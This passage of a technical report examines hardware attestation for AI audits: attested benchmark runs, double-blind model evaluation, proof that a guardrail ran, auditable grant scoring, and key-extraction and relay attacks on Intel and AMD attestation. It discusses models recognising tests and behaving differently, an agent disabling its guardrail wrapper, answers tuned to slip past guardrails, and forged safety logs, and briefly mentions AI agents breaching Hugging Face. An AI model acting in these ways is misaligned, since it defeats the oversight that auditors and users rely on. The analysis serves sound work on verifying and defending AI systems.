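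That test kept the questions in protected memory. Large datasets have to stay on disk, where the operator could swap questions after the TEE has hashed the file and before the model reads them. PAL\*M prevents this by hashing each question, together with its position in the file, as the program reads it. It multiplies the hashes together, so the order in which the program reads the questions doesn't affect the final value. With this method the test took 8.78 minutes instead of 7.80. The attestation report covers the hashes of the model, the test data and the score. It also covers the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because a developer could change the results by altering it.

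Hashing a model takes time too. For a single question to Llama, the attested run took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because PAL\*M had to hash about 15 gigabytes of weights. Over a session of 50 questions, the same work raised the total from 227 seconds to 256. A service would hash the weights once, when it loads them.

### Testing Gemini without seeing it

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind, run with four partners, on its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on audits, tested the model with prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. These prompts came from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute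 used its own secret prompts on content that is harmful in Singapore. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the exchange.

An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material: GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in the new pilot Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights.

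Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but each needs to know that the other's code won't copy its secrets out of the TEE. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let a party black out parts of its code if a program can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, can't leak a benchmark. But Gemini depends on Google's own versions of many such functions, and replacing them was too much work for the pilot, so some of the code went uninspected, with AVERI's knowledge and agreement.

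Google owned the model and ran the cloud on which the test took place, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is trustworthy as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. But AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, and it depended on Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't read them. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get an identical file, because each build includes a private signing key.

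AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them outside the TEE, so the hardware evidence covers how the answers were produced, while the score depends on AVERI's judgement. Unlike the procedure in Attestable Audits, this one has no step that publishes a signed result for customers. It mainly protects the evaluator and the developer from each other.

The legal agreements and the code review took longer than the encryption or the computing. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reported in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current confidential computing is also generally unsuited to the most powerful models, because their weights fill several terabytes of memory. Workshop participants still thought that current methods could prove which version of a model is running. Developers have a reason to want such proof, because it would also expose an employee who tampered with a model in use. Anthropic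 has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties each output to a specific set of weights.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

An audit happens once, or a few times a year, while a guardrail is supposed to work on every request. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who offers an agent to the public and claims that a well-known open-source guardrail checks it. The developer wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, and the user wants to know whether the guardrail is actually running.

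Their solution puts the guardrail in a wrapper, a public program that surrounds the agent and handles everything going in or out:

1. The TEE loads the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings, and measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's secret agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
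4. The wrapper hashes the user's request together with the response and puts the hash in an attestation report.
5. The user checks the report against the public source code and recomputes the hash.

Jin and colleagues tested the proof by changing a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials. They also altered a random byte of the report and of the response, 100 times each. The checks caught every change. These trials show that the verification software works as intended, but they did not include an attack on the TEE or an agent trying to escape from the wrapper.

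The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Generating a response took 25% to 38% longer than on an unprotected server, and the guardrails slowed down by a similar amount. In one of the two tests, a response and a safety check together took about 3.4 seconds instead of 2.5. Signing the report added a tenth of a second, and the user could verify the report in 5 milliseconds. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for the smallest ordinary server that could run the agent. It cost more mostly because the enclave has to keep its whole operating system and all its software in memory.

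The prototype's proof is weaker because its safety guardrail ran outside the TEE. The guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The wrapper sent each text to an external service, OpenRouter, and acted on the reply. The report can therefore prove that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not that the service ran that model. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the service. Running the classifier inside the TEE would remove the need for that trust, but it would require a larger server or a protected GPU.

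The other shortcut is in their public demonstration, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, where the report covers the response but not the question. In the example, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token, and the bot advises against it. That answer would be hard to reuse because it names the sum and the token, but a bare "Yes, that is safe" could be a genuine, signed response to a different question. The full design avoids this by hashing both the question and the response.

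### What a guardrail's "pass" is worth

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety, and their own measurements show why. On labelled examples from ToxicChat, Llama Guard recognised 54% of the unsafe items and correctly passed 89% of the safe ones. It therefore let 46% of the unsafe items through. For the claim that an item is safe, a "pass" has a likelihood ratio of

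$$\frac{0.89}{0.46} \approx 1.9$$

On the verbal scale for expert witnesses in England and Wales, a ratio this low does not help decide between the two possibilities. The second guardrail in the experiment, a fact-checking program called Loki, accepted 61% of true statements and 19% of false ones, a ratio of about 3.2. The same TEE signed both results, and the signatures were equally good, so an auditor has to judge each guardrail's accuracy separately.

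These ratios assume the developer isn't trying to defeat the guardrail. A hostile developer can download the same open-source guardrail and test harmful answers in private until some pass. If the agent then uses only wordings that work, the share of harmful answers that pass approaches 100% and the ratio falls to about 0.9, so a pass is no longer evidence in the agent's favour. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while every answer carries a valid proof. The proof could do harm if users take it as a reason to believe the advice.

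The agent could also attack the wrapper from within. The agent is unmeasured and runs inside the TEE, and OpenClaw can execute commands. An agent that finds a weakness in the wrapper could switch off the guardrail and still obtain valid reports, because the measurement happens before the agent is loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only written instructions from the developer, not executable code. An auditor can check that restriction in the public source code.

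Test scores also need to be judged separately. In the experiment by Schnabl and colleagues, Llama gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 ToxicChat prompts, or 2.4%. If the prompts are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%, whatever hardware ran the test. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat prompts are attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, which is about nine in 500, so the attested score is poor evidence that the model resists such attempts. Another language model decided which answers were toxic, and the signed score includes its mistakes.

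Customers can't easily judge a test like this, because the auditor keeps the questions secret and they see only a hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and code beforehand. For guardrails, Jin and colleagues hope that researchers will use benchmarks and attempted attacks to settle on a set of recommended programs. In both cases, customers rely on people who have examined the test or guardrail.

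### Models that recognise a test

A good benchmark can still mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but they may not act on it.

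*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues deliberately trained a model to do so, which shows that such a model is possible. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. At least one outside evaluator withheld its assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

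Attestation can expose a developer who submits one model for testing and serves another, because the two models' weights have different hashes. But if the same model refuses dangerous requests in the test and answers them in service, the hashes match and every signature in the chain is valid, so attestation can't expose the difference in behavior.

Attested hardware could still help an auditor investigate. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity during a test, and it then behaved as it did with real users. Methods like this need access to the weights, which developers rarely give to outsiders. In Attestable Audits, the auditor supplies the test code and the TEE holds the weights. The code could in principle examine the model's internals and release only the result, though nobody in these experiments tried this.

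Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a customer who gets a bad answer in ordinary service could also take the signed answer and its report to a regulator as proof of a shortcoming in the audit. The developer would find it hard to deny that the tested model had produced the answer. If many such answers differ from the test results, the regulator has evidence of the discrepancy, whether or not the model recognised the test.

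### Compared with an ordinary audit

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on much weaker records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks testing the model through the company's service and largely accept what the company tells them about everything else. At the second, auditors spend months, read samples of the company's training and testing logs, interview staff and repeat some of its tests. They may catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them.

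Hardware attestation appears only at the fourth level, where the auditor must rule out deliberate deception by a well-funded company. Brundage and colleagues did not consider this level feasible in January 2026 but thought it might be in late 2027 if investment began soon. A fourth-level audit would also involve unannounced inspections and taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. They loosely estimated that it would cost several million dollars a year, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit.

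The prototypes make some of the steps checkable much earlier and more cheaply, though only for models that fit into a TEE.

| Question | What an ordinary auditor relies on | What an attested run can add |
|---|---|---|
| Which model took the test? | The company's statement | A hash that measured code computed from the weights |
| Did the company run its own tests as it says? | Sampled logs and repeated tests | Hashes of the questions, the code and the score |
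| Do customers get the tested model? | Statistical comparison of answers | The same hash in the report for each answer |
| Did the guardrail check this response? | The company's settings and logs | A report that covers the guardrail and the response |
| Do the questions cover the real dangers? | Expert judgement | Nothing |
| Does the model behave the same way outside tests? | Further investigation | Signed examples from ordinary use |

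Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a form of cheating that the third and fourth rows would make difficult. A developer receives an auditor's query but reports the model's response to a different input that makes the model look better. The researchers trained detection programs on 1,500 small models and found that access to the models' internal layers mattered most for catching the switch. With a signed answer, the auditor wouldn't need that access, because the report covers both the prompt and the response. The auditor would need to encrypt the query for the TEE, or the developer could replace it before it got there.

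Attestation doesn't change the terms on which a company lets auditors in. Goyal and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Hardware-signed logs might have helped them check that the records they received were unaltered, but the questions, the access to the model and the redactions would still have depended on their agreement with OpenAI.

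## Institutional review: grant applications scored by a language model

When a public agency rejects a grant application, the researcher may be able to appeal, and the appeal board has to establish how the agency reached its decision. If a language model scored the application, the board needs a record of the model's input and output.

In June 2026 CRANE (2026), a publicly funded network for cyber security research in the UK, invited applications for pilot projects of up to £50,000. It stated in the call that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and an award panel would decide the final ranking. By September AI had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, CRANE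 agreed to redo the review (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). It had promised to keep a record of its decision-making until 2030, but didn't specify in the call what the record would contain.

### What the agency wants to keep secret

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a hardware-attested record for grant evaluations that use a language model. Applicants want to know that the agency used the announced model, scoring rubric and prompt on their files. The agency doesn't want to publish these, because applicants could then tailor their applications to the model instead of improving their science.

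Agencies already publish part of this material. CRANE's call listed seven assessment criteria, and Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, wrote their prompts from criteria on a funder's website. Agencies mainly keep secret the exact prompt, any weighting of the criteria, and the choice of model. An applicant who had all of these could privately score drafts until one did well.

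### Five layers

Bicakci's design divides the work between ordinary software and a TEE:

1. Ordinary software hashes the submitted file, converts it to plain text and hashes the text. It strips out metadata and hidden content, and flags wording that looks like an instruction to the model, such as white letters on a white page asking for the maximum score.
2. The TEE starts, and the processor signs a measurement that covers the model, rubric, prompt and settings. An independent verifier compares it with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted the policy.
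3. Inside the TEE, software checks the hash of the converted text, adds the prompt and rubric, and runs the model. The model returns scores, reasons, an estimate of its uncertainty, and points for reviewers to examine.
4. The TEE signs the results and the hashes with a key it created for that session. Bicakci calls this package the attested evaluation bundle.
5. The agency stores the bundle in a Merkle-tree log and shows it to a human panel, which makes the funding decision and records it separately.

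The manifest's hashes don't reveal the rubric's wording, but the model's hash could reveal which model the agency uses. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can hash the public files and look for a match. Thelwall and colleagues had to use downloadable models because the funder wanted the applications to stay in a secure environment, so an agency's model could easily be identified this way. To prevent this, the agency could mix a secret value into the hash and give that value only to auditors.

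Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer an independent custodian.

### What an outsider can check

| Item in the bundle | What it identifies | What the appeal board needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the submitted file | The file that the agency received | The applicant's own copy |
| Hash of the converted text | The text that entered the TEE | The file and the conversion program |
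| Hash of the full model input | The prompt, rubric and text together | Confidential access to the prompt and rubric |
| Output and its hash | The scores and reasons | The bundle itself |
| Measurement and attestation report | The model, rubric, prompt, settings and software | The manifest and the manufacturer's certificates |
| Time stamp | The date, from an outside time-stamping service | The service's certificate |
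| Signature | Everything above | The session's public key, and proof that it came from the TEE |

Bicakci lists five checks for anyone who holds the bundle. The attestation signature must lead back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match the manifest, and the output must match its hash. The submission hash must match the file in the agency's system, though an applicant should use their own copy of the file because the agency controls that system. The time stamp must be older than the dispute.

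This list omits the signature on the bundle, which is essential. Somebody who edits the score can also recompute the output's hash, and the third check will then succeed. Bicakci states that the attestation report certifies the session key, but gives the report as

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{CPU}}(M \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

where $M$ is the measurement. The key does not appear in it. An implementer would have to add a hash of the public key, as the logger on the AMD server does. Otherwise an insider could copy a genuine report into a new bundle, change the score and sign with a key of their own.

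### One contested application

Suppose an agency rejects an application, reporting that the model scored it 3.9 on a scale of 1 to 6, with a cut-off of 4.0. The applicant alleges that the original score was 4.4 and that an official lowered it. If the signatures verify and the bundle contains 3.9, nobody changed the score after it left the TEE. If the signatures verify and the bundle contains 4.4, the applicant has proof that the agency reported the wrong score.

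The applicant also suspects that the agency used a harsher prompt on this file than on the others. A different prompt can easily account for a tenth of a point. Thelwall and colleagues scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. On one funding call, Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, gave an average score of 4.82 with a long prompt and 4.41 with a short one. The agency can adjust the cut-off if every application gets the short prompt, but an applicant who is the only one to get it loses about 0.4 points. The board can reject this allegation if the measurement matches the manifest and the manifest allows only one prompt and predates the call.

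A third complaint is that the model criticised the application for having no timeline, although there was a timeline chart on page 9. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) worked with six real applications and found that timelines often appeared only as images, so they rewrote them as text tables. Bicakci's conversion keeps only readable text and section headings, so the chart could be lost without anyone acting dishonestly, and every hash would still match. The board would have to compare the converted text with the original file.

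Because the conversion happens outside the TEE, the software doing it could also drop a paragraph and hash the rest. The board can detect this by running the approved converter on the applicant's file and comparing the hashes. Moving the converter into the TEE would give stronger protection. The list of flagged passages also needs protection, because Bicakci describes it as part of the bundle but leaves it out of the items that the TEE signs.

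The bundle doesn't help if the applicant argues that the rubric favours fashionable topics or that 3.9 is a poor judgement of the application. It would look the same whether or not these claims were true, so its likelihood ratio for them is 1. The board would need evidence about the model's judgement, and Thelwall and colleagues provide some. They averaged ten Gemma scores per application and correlated the resulting rankings with the experts', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between reviewers. With individual panel members it was 0.14, well below the 0.38 between panel members. The models tested were all small enough to run offline and were given only two of the six sections that the criteria covered, so the best current models might do better.

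A bundle also wouldn't have answered the complaint against CRANE that no human had read the rejected applications. Only the reviewers' own records could show whether someone had. Some funders object to any machine assessment of merit. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbid reviewers to delegate that judgement even to a model that runs privately on their own computers. Attestation can't answer this objection, because the council's rule would still apply if the model ran exactly as announced.

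### Several runs, one filed

An official who wants a particular result may be able to get it without altering anything. A model's answers vary between runs, so the official can run the same application several times and file only the bundle with the preferred score. Each bundle is genuine and would pass all five of Bicakci's checks.

Scores vary enough for this to work. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a test in which a language model judged answers to a fixed set of prompts. When the test was repeated with nothing changed, the overall score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Thorne and colleagues also report high variability in grant reviews. Reviewing an application section by section gave more reliable scores than reviewing it in one pass, but a simulated panel of five reviewers did no better than the single pass.

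Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application clears the cut-off in 80% of runs. An honest single run rejects it with probability 0.20. If an official runs it five times and the runs are independent, the chance of getting at least one rejection to file is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

The same trick gives a favoured application that clears the cut-off in only 20% of runs a 67% chance of success.

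Bicakci's list of threats does not include repeated runs. In the design, each bundle leaves the TEE before it enters the log, so the official can discard it on the way.

A run counter would close most of this gap. The TEE could count the runs for each submission hash and put the number in the signed bundle, so that a filed bundle marked "run 4" would raise an obvious question. A count in the TEE's own memory would start again after a restart, so an outside register, perhaps under the appeal board's control, should keep it:

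1. Before running the model, the TEE sends the register the submission hash and a nonce.
2. The register records the request and returns a signed run number with the nonce.
3. The TEE runs the model, puts the run number in the bundle, and sends the register the bundle's hash.
4. The TEE releases the score to the agency only after the register confirms that it has the hash.

The order of the last two steps matters because an official can still switch off the server during a run, but only before seeing the score. The register would then show a run that started and never finished, and the agency would have to explain it. The official could avoid the counter by changing one byte of the file, which gives it a new hash, but couldn't file the result because the hash wouldn't match the applicant's copy.

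The counter reveals extra runs but not which one should count. The agency could claim that the first three runs had technical faults. It should therefore commit in advance to how many runs it will do, how it will combine the scores, and which faults justify another run. More than one run can be good practice. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) submitted each application to each model five times and averaged the scores. An agency that did the same would have to file all five bundles.

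The agency could also commit to the random numbers, for example by having the TEE compute them from the submission hash and a public lottery draw held after the closing date. Repeating a run would then usually give the same answer, so the official would gain little by doing it. Small differences in rounding could still change a score, so the counter would remain useful.

### What exists so far

Bicakci's paper presents a design without a prototype or measurements, and the run counter described here is a further proposal that nobody in these studies has built. The prototypes for attested safety tests show that the central step is feasible: running a known model on a known input and signing the result. They don't establish how much delay this would add to scoring grant applications. Thorne and colleagues' prompts often exceeded 30,000 tokens, far more than a multiple-choice question. Bicakci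 advises agencies to measure the delay on their own systems.

Existing experiments with AI in grant review rely on human checks instead of attestation. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe an algorithm at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain that suggests which immature applications to remove, with a person overseeing the decision. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder behind CRANE, says it plans to start with past applications and compare what AI would have concluded with the original decisions. Such a trial would also be a safe place to test attested bundles, since no applicant's funding would depend on them.

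### Ethics boards and hiring panels

An ethics board that used a model to screen research plans could adopt the same hashes, manifest and run register. It would have less reason to hide its rubric, because a researcher who rewrites a consent form to meet published rules is doing what the board wants. Boards often ask for changes and review the plan again, so several runs on successive versions would be normal. The register would have to link the versions so that a researcher could tell a legitimate second review from a rerun made to get a different answer.

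Repeated runs may matter less where the criteria are simple. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) split exam marking into explicit yes-or-no criteria, and two runs differed by an average of only 0.578 points out of 40. "Does the plan include a consent form?" is much closer to such a criterion than "Is the risk justified?" Consistent marks can still be wrong. The model's marks differed from those of human graders by about 1.9 points, more than three times the difference between the two runs.

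Hiring panels have the same reason as funding agencies to keep prompts secret. A rejected candidate could use a bundle to check that the employer's software scored the right CV with the announced model. A complaint of discrimination is harder to check, because one candidate's bundle contains nothing about how the model scored others. An auditor with every candidate's bundle could compare scores between groups, using separate data on who belonged to which group. The auditor would need the run register to confirm that no bundles were missing, and the comparison would still leave out interviews and anyone a recruiter rejected before the model scored their application.

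## When signing keys leak or the wrong machine answers

Anyone who relies on a hardware signature assumes that only the protected code in a genuine chip could have produced it. Between September 2025 and May 2026, researchers published attacks that break this assumption on Intel and AMD servers. Other researchers showed that a reader can receive a genuine attestation report while communicating with the wrong machine.

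### Intel keys for under $1,000

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes how the team built its equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

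Researchers obtained a signing key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust rating. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and the key then certifies the machine's attestation keys. Anyone who holds it can sign a report with any measurement, for software running on any computer, even one with no protection. An operator could run a dishonest logger on an ordinary server, forge a report with the approved logger's measurement, and pass every check an auditor makes.

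Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check while running the work unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. The example server puts a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's report, but this doesn't help against someone who can forge the CPU's report.

The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5, AMD's newest generation of server processors, the team extracted a signing key that ordinary encryption software was using inside a protected virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. But software also keeps a log's signing key inside a protected virtual machine. An operator who steals that key can sign any entry, and the attestation report behind the log is still genuine.

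Intel's public response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. WireTap, disclosed a month before the TEE.fail attack, extracted a comparable key from older Intel servers with DDR4 memory, also for under $1,000 and in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

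Neither manufacturer plans a fix. Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. Intel has also indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so the weakness will remain in those processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported that software can reduce the risk, but probably at a high cost. At the time of the disclosure, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

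In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Bruce Schneier, who co-designed the 1998 logging scheme for untrusted machines, rejects the manufacturers' defence. He argues that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to resist. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that protected virtual machines have become a cloud technology, so manufacturers expect the cloud company to keep attackers away from the machines. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security, but much less so for an auditor who suspects the operator, if the operator owns the building.

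Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that the real system restricts access to the hardware. BuilderNet's defence therefore depends on custody of the server, which the chip can't control.

### The root secret of EPYC Milan

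Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors needs no physical access. The attacker needs administrator rights and the ability to replace the server's firmware, both of which an operator normally has on its own machines. The attack requires no special equipment, and the code is public.

Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives every version of its attestation key. Anyone who has that secret can sign reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. An auditor can't prevent such forgeries by requiring a minimum version, because the forger can claim a higher one.

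The attack's first step, MilanLaunchy, exploits a flaw in old firmware to run the attacker's code on AMD's secure processor. AMD contained this flaw in 2021 by raising the firmware's version number, so that an attacker who went back to the old firmware got only the old version's key. The second step, BadFuse, uses the attacker's code on the processor to reach the root secret, so the attacker is no longer limited to the old version's key.

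AMD's May notice, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls the first step a "legacy attack" and states that it is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. That protects a server that stays on new firmware. But Shen and Qin found that nothing in a Milan chip prevents someone from reinstalling the old version, and an operator who wants to forge a log would have reason to do so. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy.

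The newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors make an additional check that stops MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin tested only Milan chips, so their experiments don't show whether BadFuse would work on a newer chip if someone found another way in.

An auditor can at least recognise the affected processors, because AMD uses a separate intermediate key for each processor family, as Asad and colleagues describe. The certificates therefore show whether a report comes from a Milan chip. Using the alternative key that AMD issues to cloud companies does not avoid the problem on Milan, because the compromised key protects the alternative key on its way to the chip.

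### A genuine report from another machine

Customers and auditors usually reach a server over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so that the person connecting knows the protected software is at the other end. In many products, the server sends the report while the two sides are setting up the connection.

In a relay attack, the attacker passes on a genuine attestation report from a protected machine while the customer is connected to the attacker's own machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and found that none was secure. The relay vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

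The attacker needs no physical access, but may need a key. Some designs put only a nonce in the report, so a relay works without a key. Stronger designs also include the server's certificate. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that a relay against these works only if the attacker has the matching private key or the attestation key. Sakurai argues that such a key would leak only through a physical attack, but excludes software bugs from the analysis.

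Bad random numbers are another possible cause. Some Zen 5 processors had a fault that made them return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues don't claim that any product generated a guessable key as a result, but a log key generated from such numbers could be guessable. The attestation report proves that the measured logger supplied the public key, but not that the private key is hard to guess.

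The affected products include Cocos AI, software from Privasys, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a design that Meta uses for its AI services. Sardar writes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an extensive review of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits missed the problem. The vendor of Cocos AI published a warning in March 2026, more than five months after Sardar's team first contacted it. In September, Privasys retired its early-attestation code and switched to attesting after the connection is complete, when the report can include a secret that only the two ends share. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable that month.

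A relay attack does not damage a log whose entries carry signatures from a log key bound to an attestation report. It doesn't matter who delivered the file, because the attacker can't change an entry without breaking its signature. The attack matters when the reader relies on the connection itself:

- The auditor downloads an unsigned log over an attested connection. The attacker can send any log at all.
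- The auditor accepts a public log key because it arrived over that connection, without looking for its hash in the report. The attacker can supply a key of their own.
- A customer sends a request. The attacker's machine can read it, alter it or answer it, and the genuine log will have either the altered request or nothing.

In a related attack, which Sardar calls diversion, the connection goes to a different protected machine with the same measurement. If an operator runs two identical servers and the safety filter crashes on one, an auditor who asks for that server's log may receive the other's, in which every signature is valid and no crash appears. The auditor can tell the servers apart by the chip identifier in the AMD report, but only by already knowing which chip handled the customer's request. A signed receipt that includes the identifier would provide that information.

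### Inventing and back-dating a log

The damage depends on which key the thief has.

| Stolen key | What the thief can forge | What an auditor can no longer trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private key of an attested connection | The identity of the server at the other end | Anything that only the connection protected |
| Log key | Any entry signed with that key | That log, except for parts with an outside copy or anchor |
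| Intel's certifying key for one machine | Reports with any measurement and any log key | Every log that relies on that machine's identity |
| Root secret of a Milan chip | The same, for any firmware version | Every log that relies on that chip's identity |

Suppose the operator extracts an attestation key in June, after the customer has complained about request 8841. The operator creates a new log key and uses the extracted key to sign an attestation report for it, listing the approved logger's measurement and the firmware versions that were current in March. The operator then writes a month of entries in which the filter always ran. The hash chain is intact, every signature verifies, and the certificates lead to the manufacturer's root key, so nobody can tell from these records alone that they were made in June.

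The auditor can expose the forgery only with evidence that left the operator's control in March. A hash of the log published in March would work, because the invented entries won't match it. The auditor could also use its own record of a nonce it sent in March and the public log key it received in reply. Entries anchored before the key leaked therefore keep most of their value as evidence.

The operator should anchor the attestation report and the public log key together with the entries. Otherwise the operator could keep an ordinary software log in March, publish its hash on time, and forge a report in June that makes the log's signing key look hardware-protected. The entries would still date from March, but the hardware evidence would be false.

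It is harder to say when a key leaked. The weakness behind TEE.fail was in the processors when Intel sold them, so an operator could in principle have extracted a key long before October 2025. A hash published in March 2025 rules out later changes to the log, but it can't prove that the key was safe then. An auditor can still reasonably give more weight to older anchored logs, because before TEE.fail people thought the necessary equipment cost $170,000, and before Shen and Qin's work nobody had published a software-only way to extract Milan's root secret.

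Changing the log key often, as forward-integrity schemes do, protects entries written in March from someone who steals the current log key in June. A thief who has the attestation key can still make up keys, claim they were used in March, and forge attestation reports for them.

### How much custody matters

In the invented figures for request 8841, a hardware signature reduced the probability of a false entry to 0.05 and gave a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose that the server is in the operator's own building. Suppose also that in a quarter of the cases where the filter did not run and no other trick would have worked, the operator would extract a key and forge the entry. The probability of finding a false entry becomes

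$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25 \approx 0.29$$

and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.29, or about 3.3. If a neutral company keeps the server and the chance of a key theft is only 1%, the ratio is about 16.

A promptly anchored software log had a ratio of 9.5 under the earlier assumptions, so a hardware-signed log in the operator's own building can be weaker evidence. The operator can also anchor the hardware-signed log. If four out of five key thefts would happen only after a complaint, prompt anchoring would prevent those forgeries and raise the log's ratio from 3.3 to about 9.7.

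The operator could use a key from a second-hand Intel server to forge reports for software running anywhere, so it might not have to touch the server that runs the AI system. The forged reports would carry the second-hand server's identity, so to catch the substitution, an auditor would have to check that they came from the expected chip, not just from a genuine one.

### Revocation depends on someone noticing

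A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a leaked key, and verifiers will then reject its signatures. But someone has to report the leak first. An operator would want to report a stolen key, but not one it had extracted itself to falsify its own log.

The usual warning systems don't help much. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has a CVE number, which most security software uses to look up known flaws, and the server from which Chuang and colleagues took their key was rated fully up to date. That rating is based on the versions of a machine's firmware and settings, so it doesn't show whether someone has opened the case.

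Revocation also affects good signatures along with bad ones. Once Intel revokes a machine's certificate, a genuine log from March fails the same check as a log forged in June. The auditor then has to judge the old log by its anchors and by who had access to the server at the time. A cautious auditor would accept only entries anchored while someone independent could vouch for who had custody of the machine.

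### Evidence of who holds the machine

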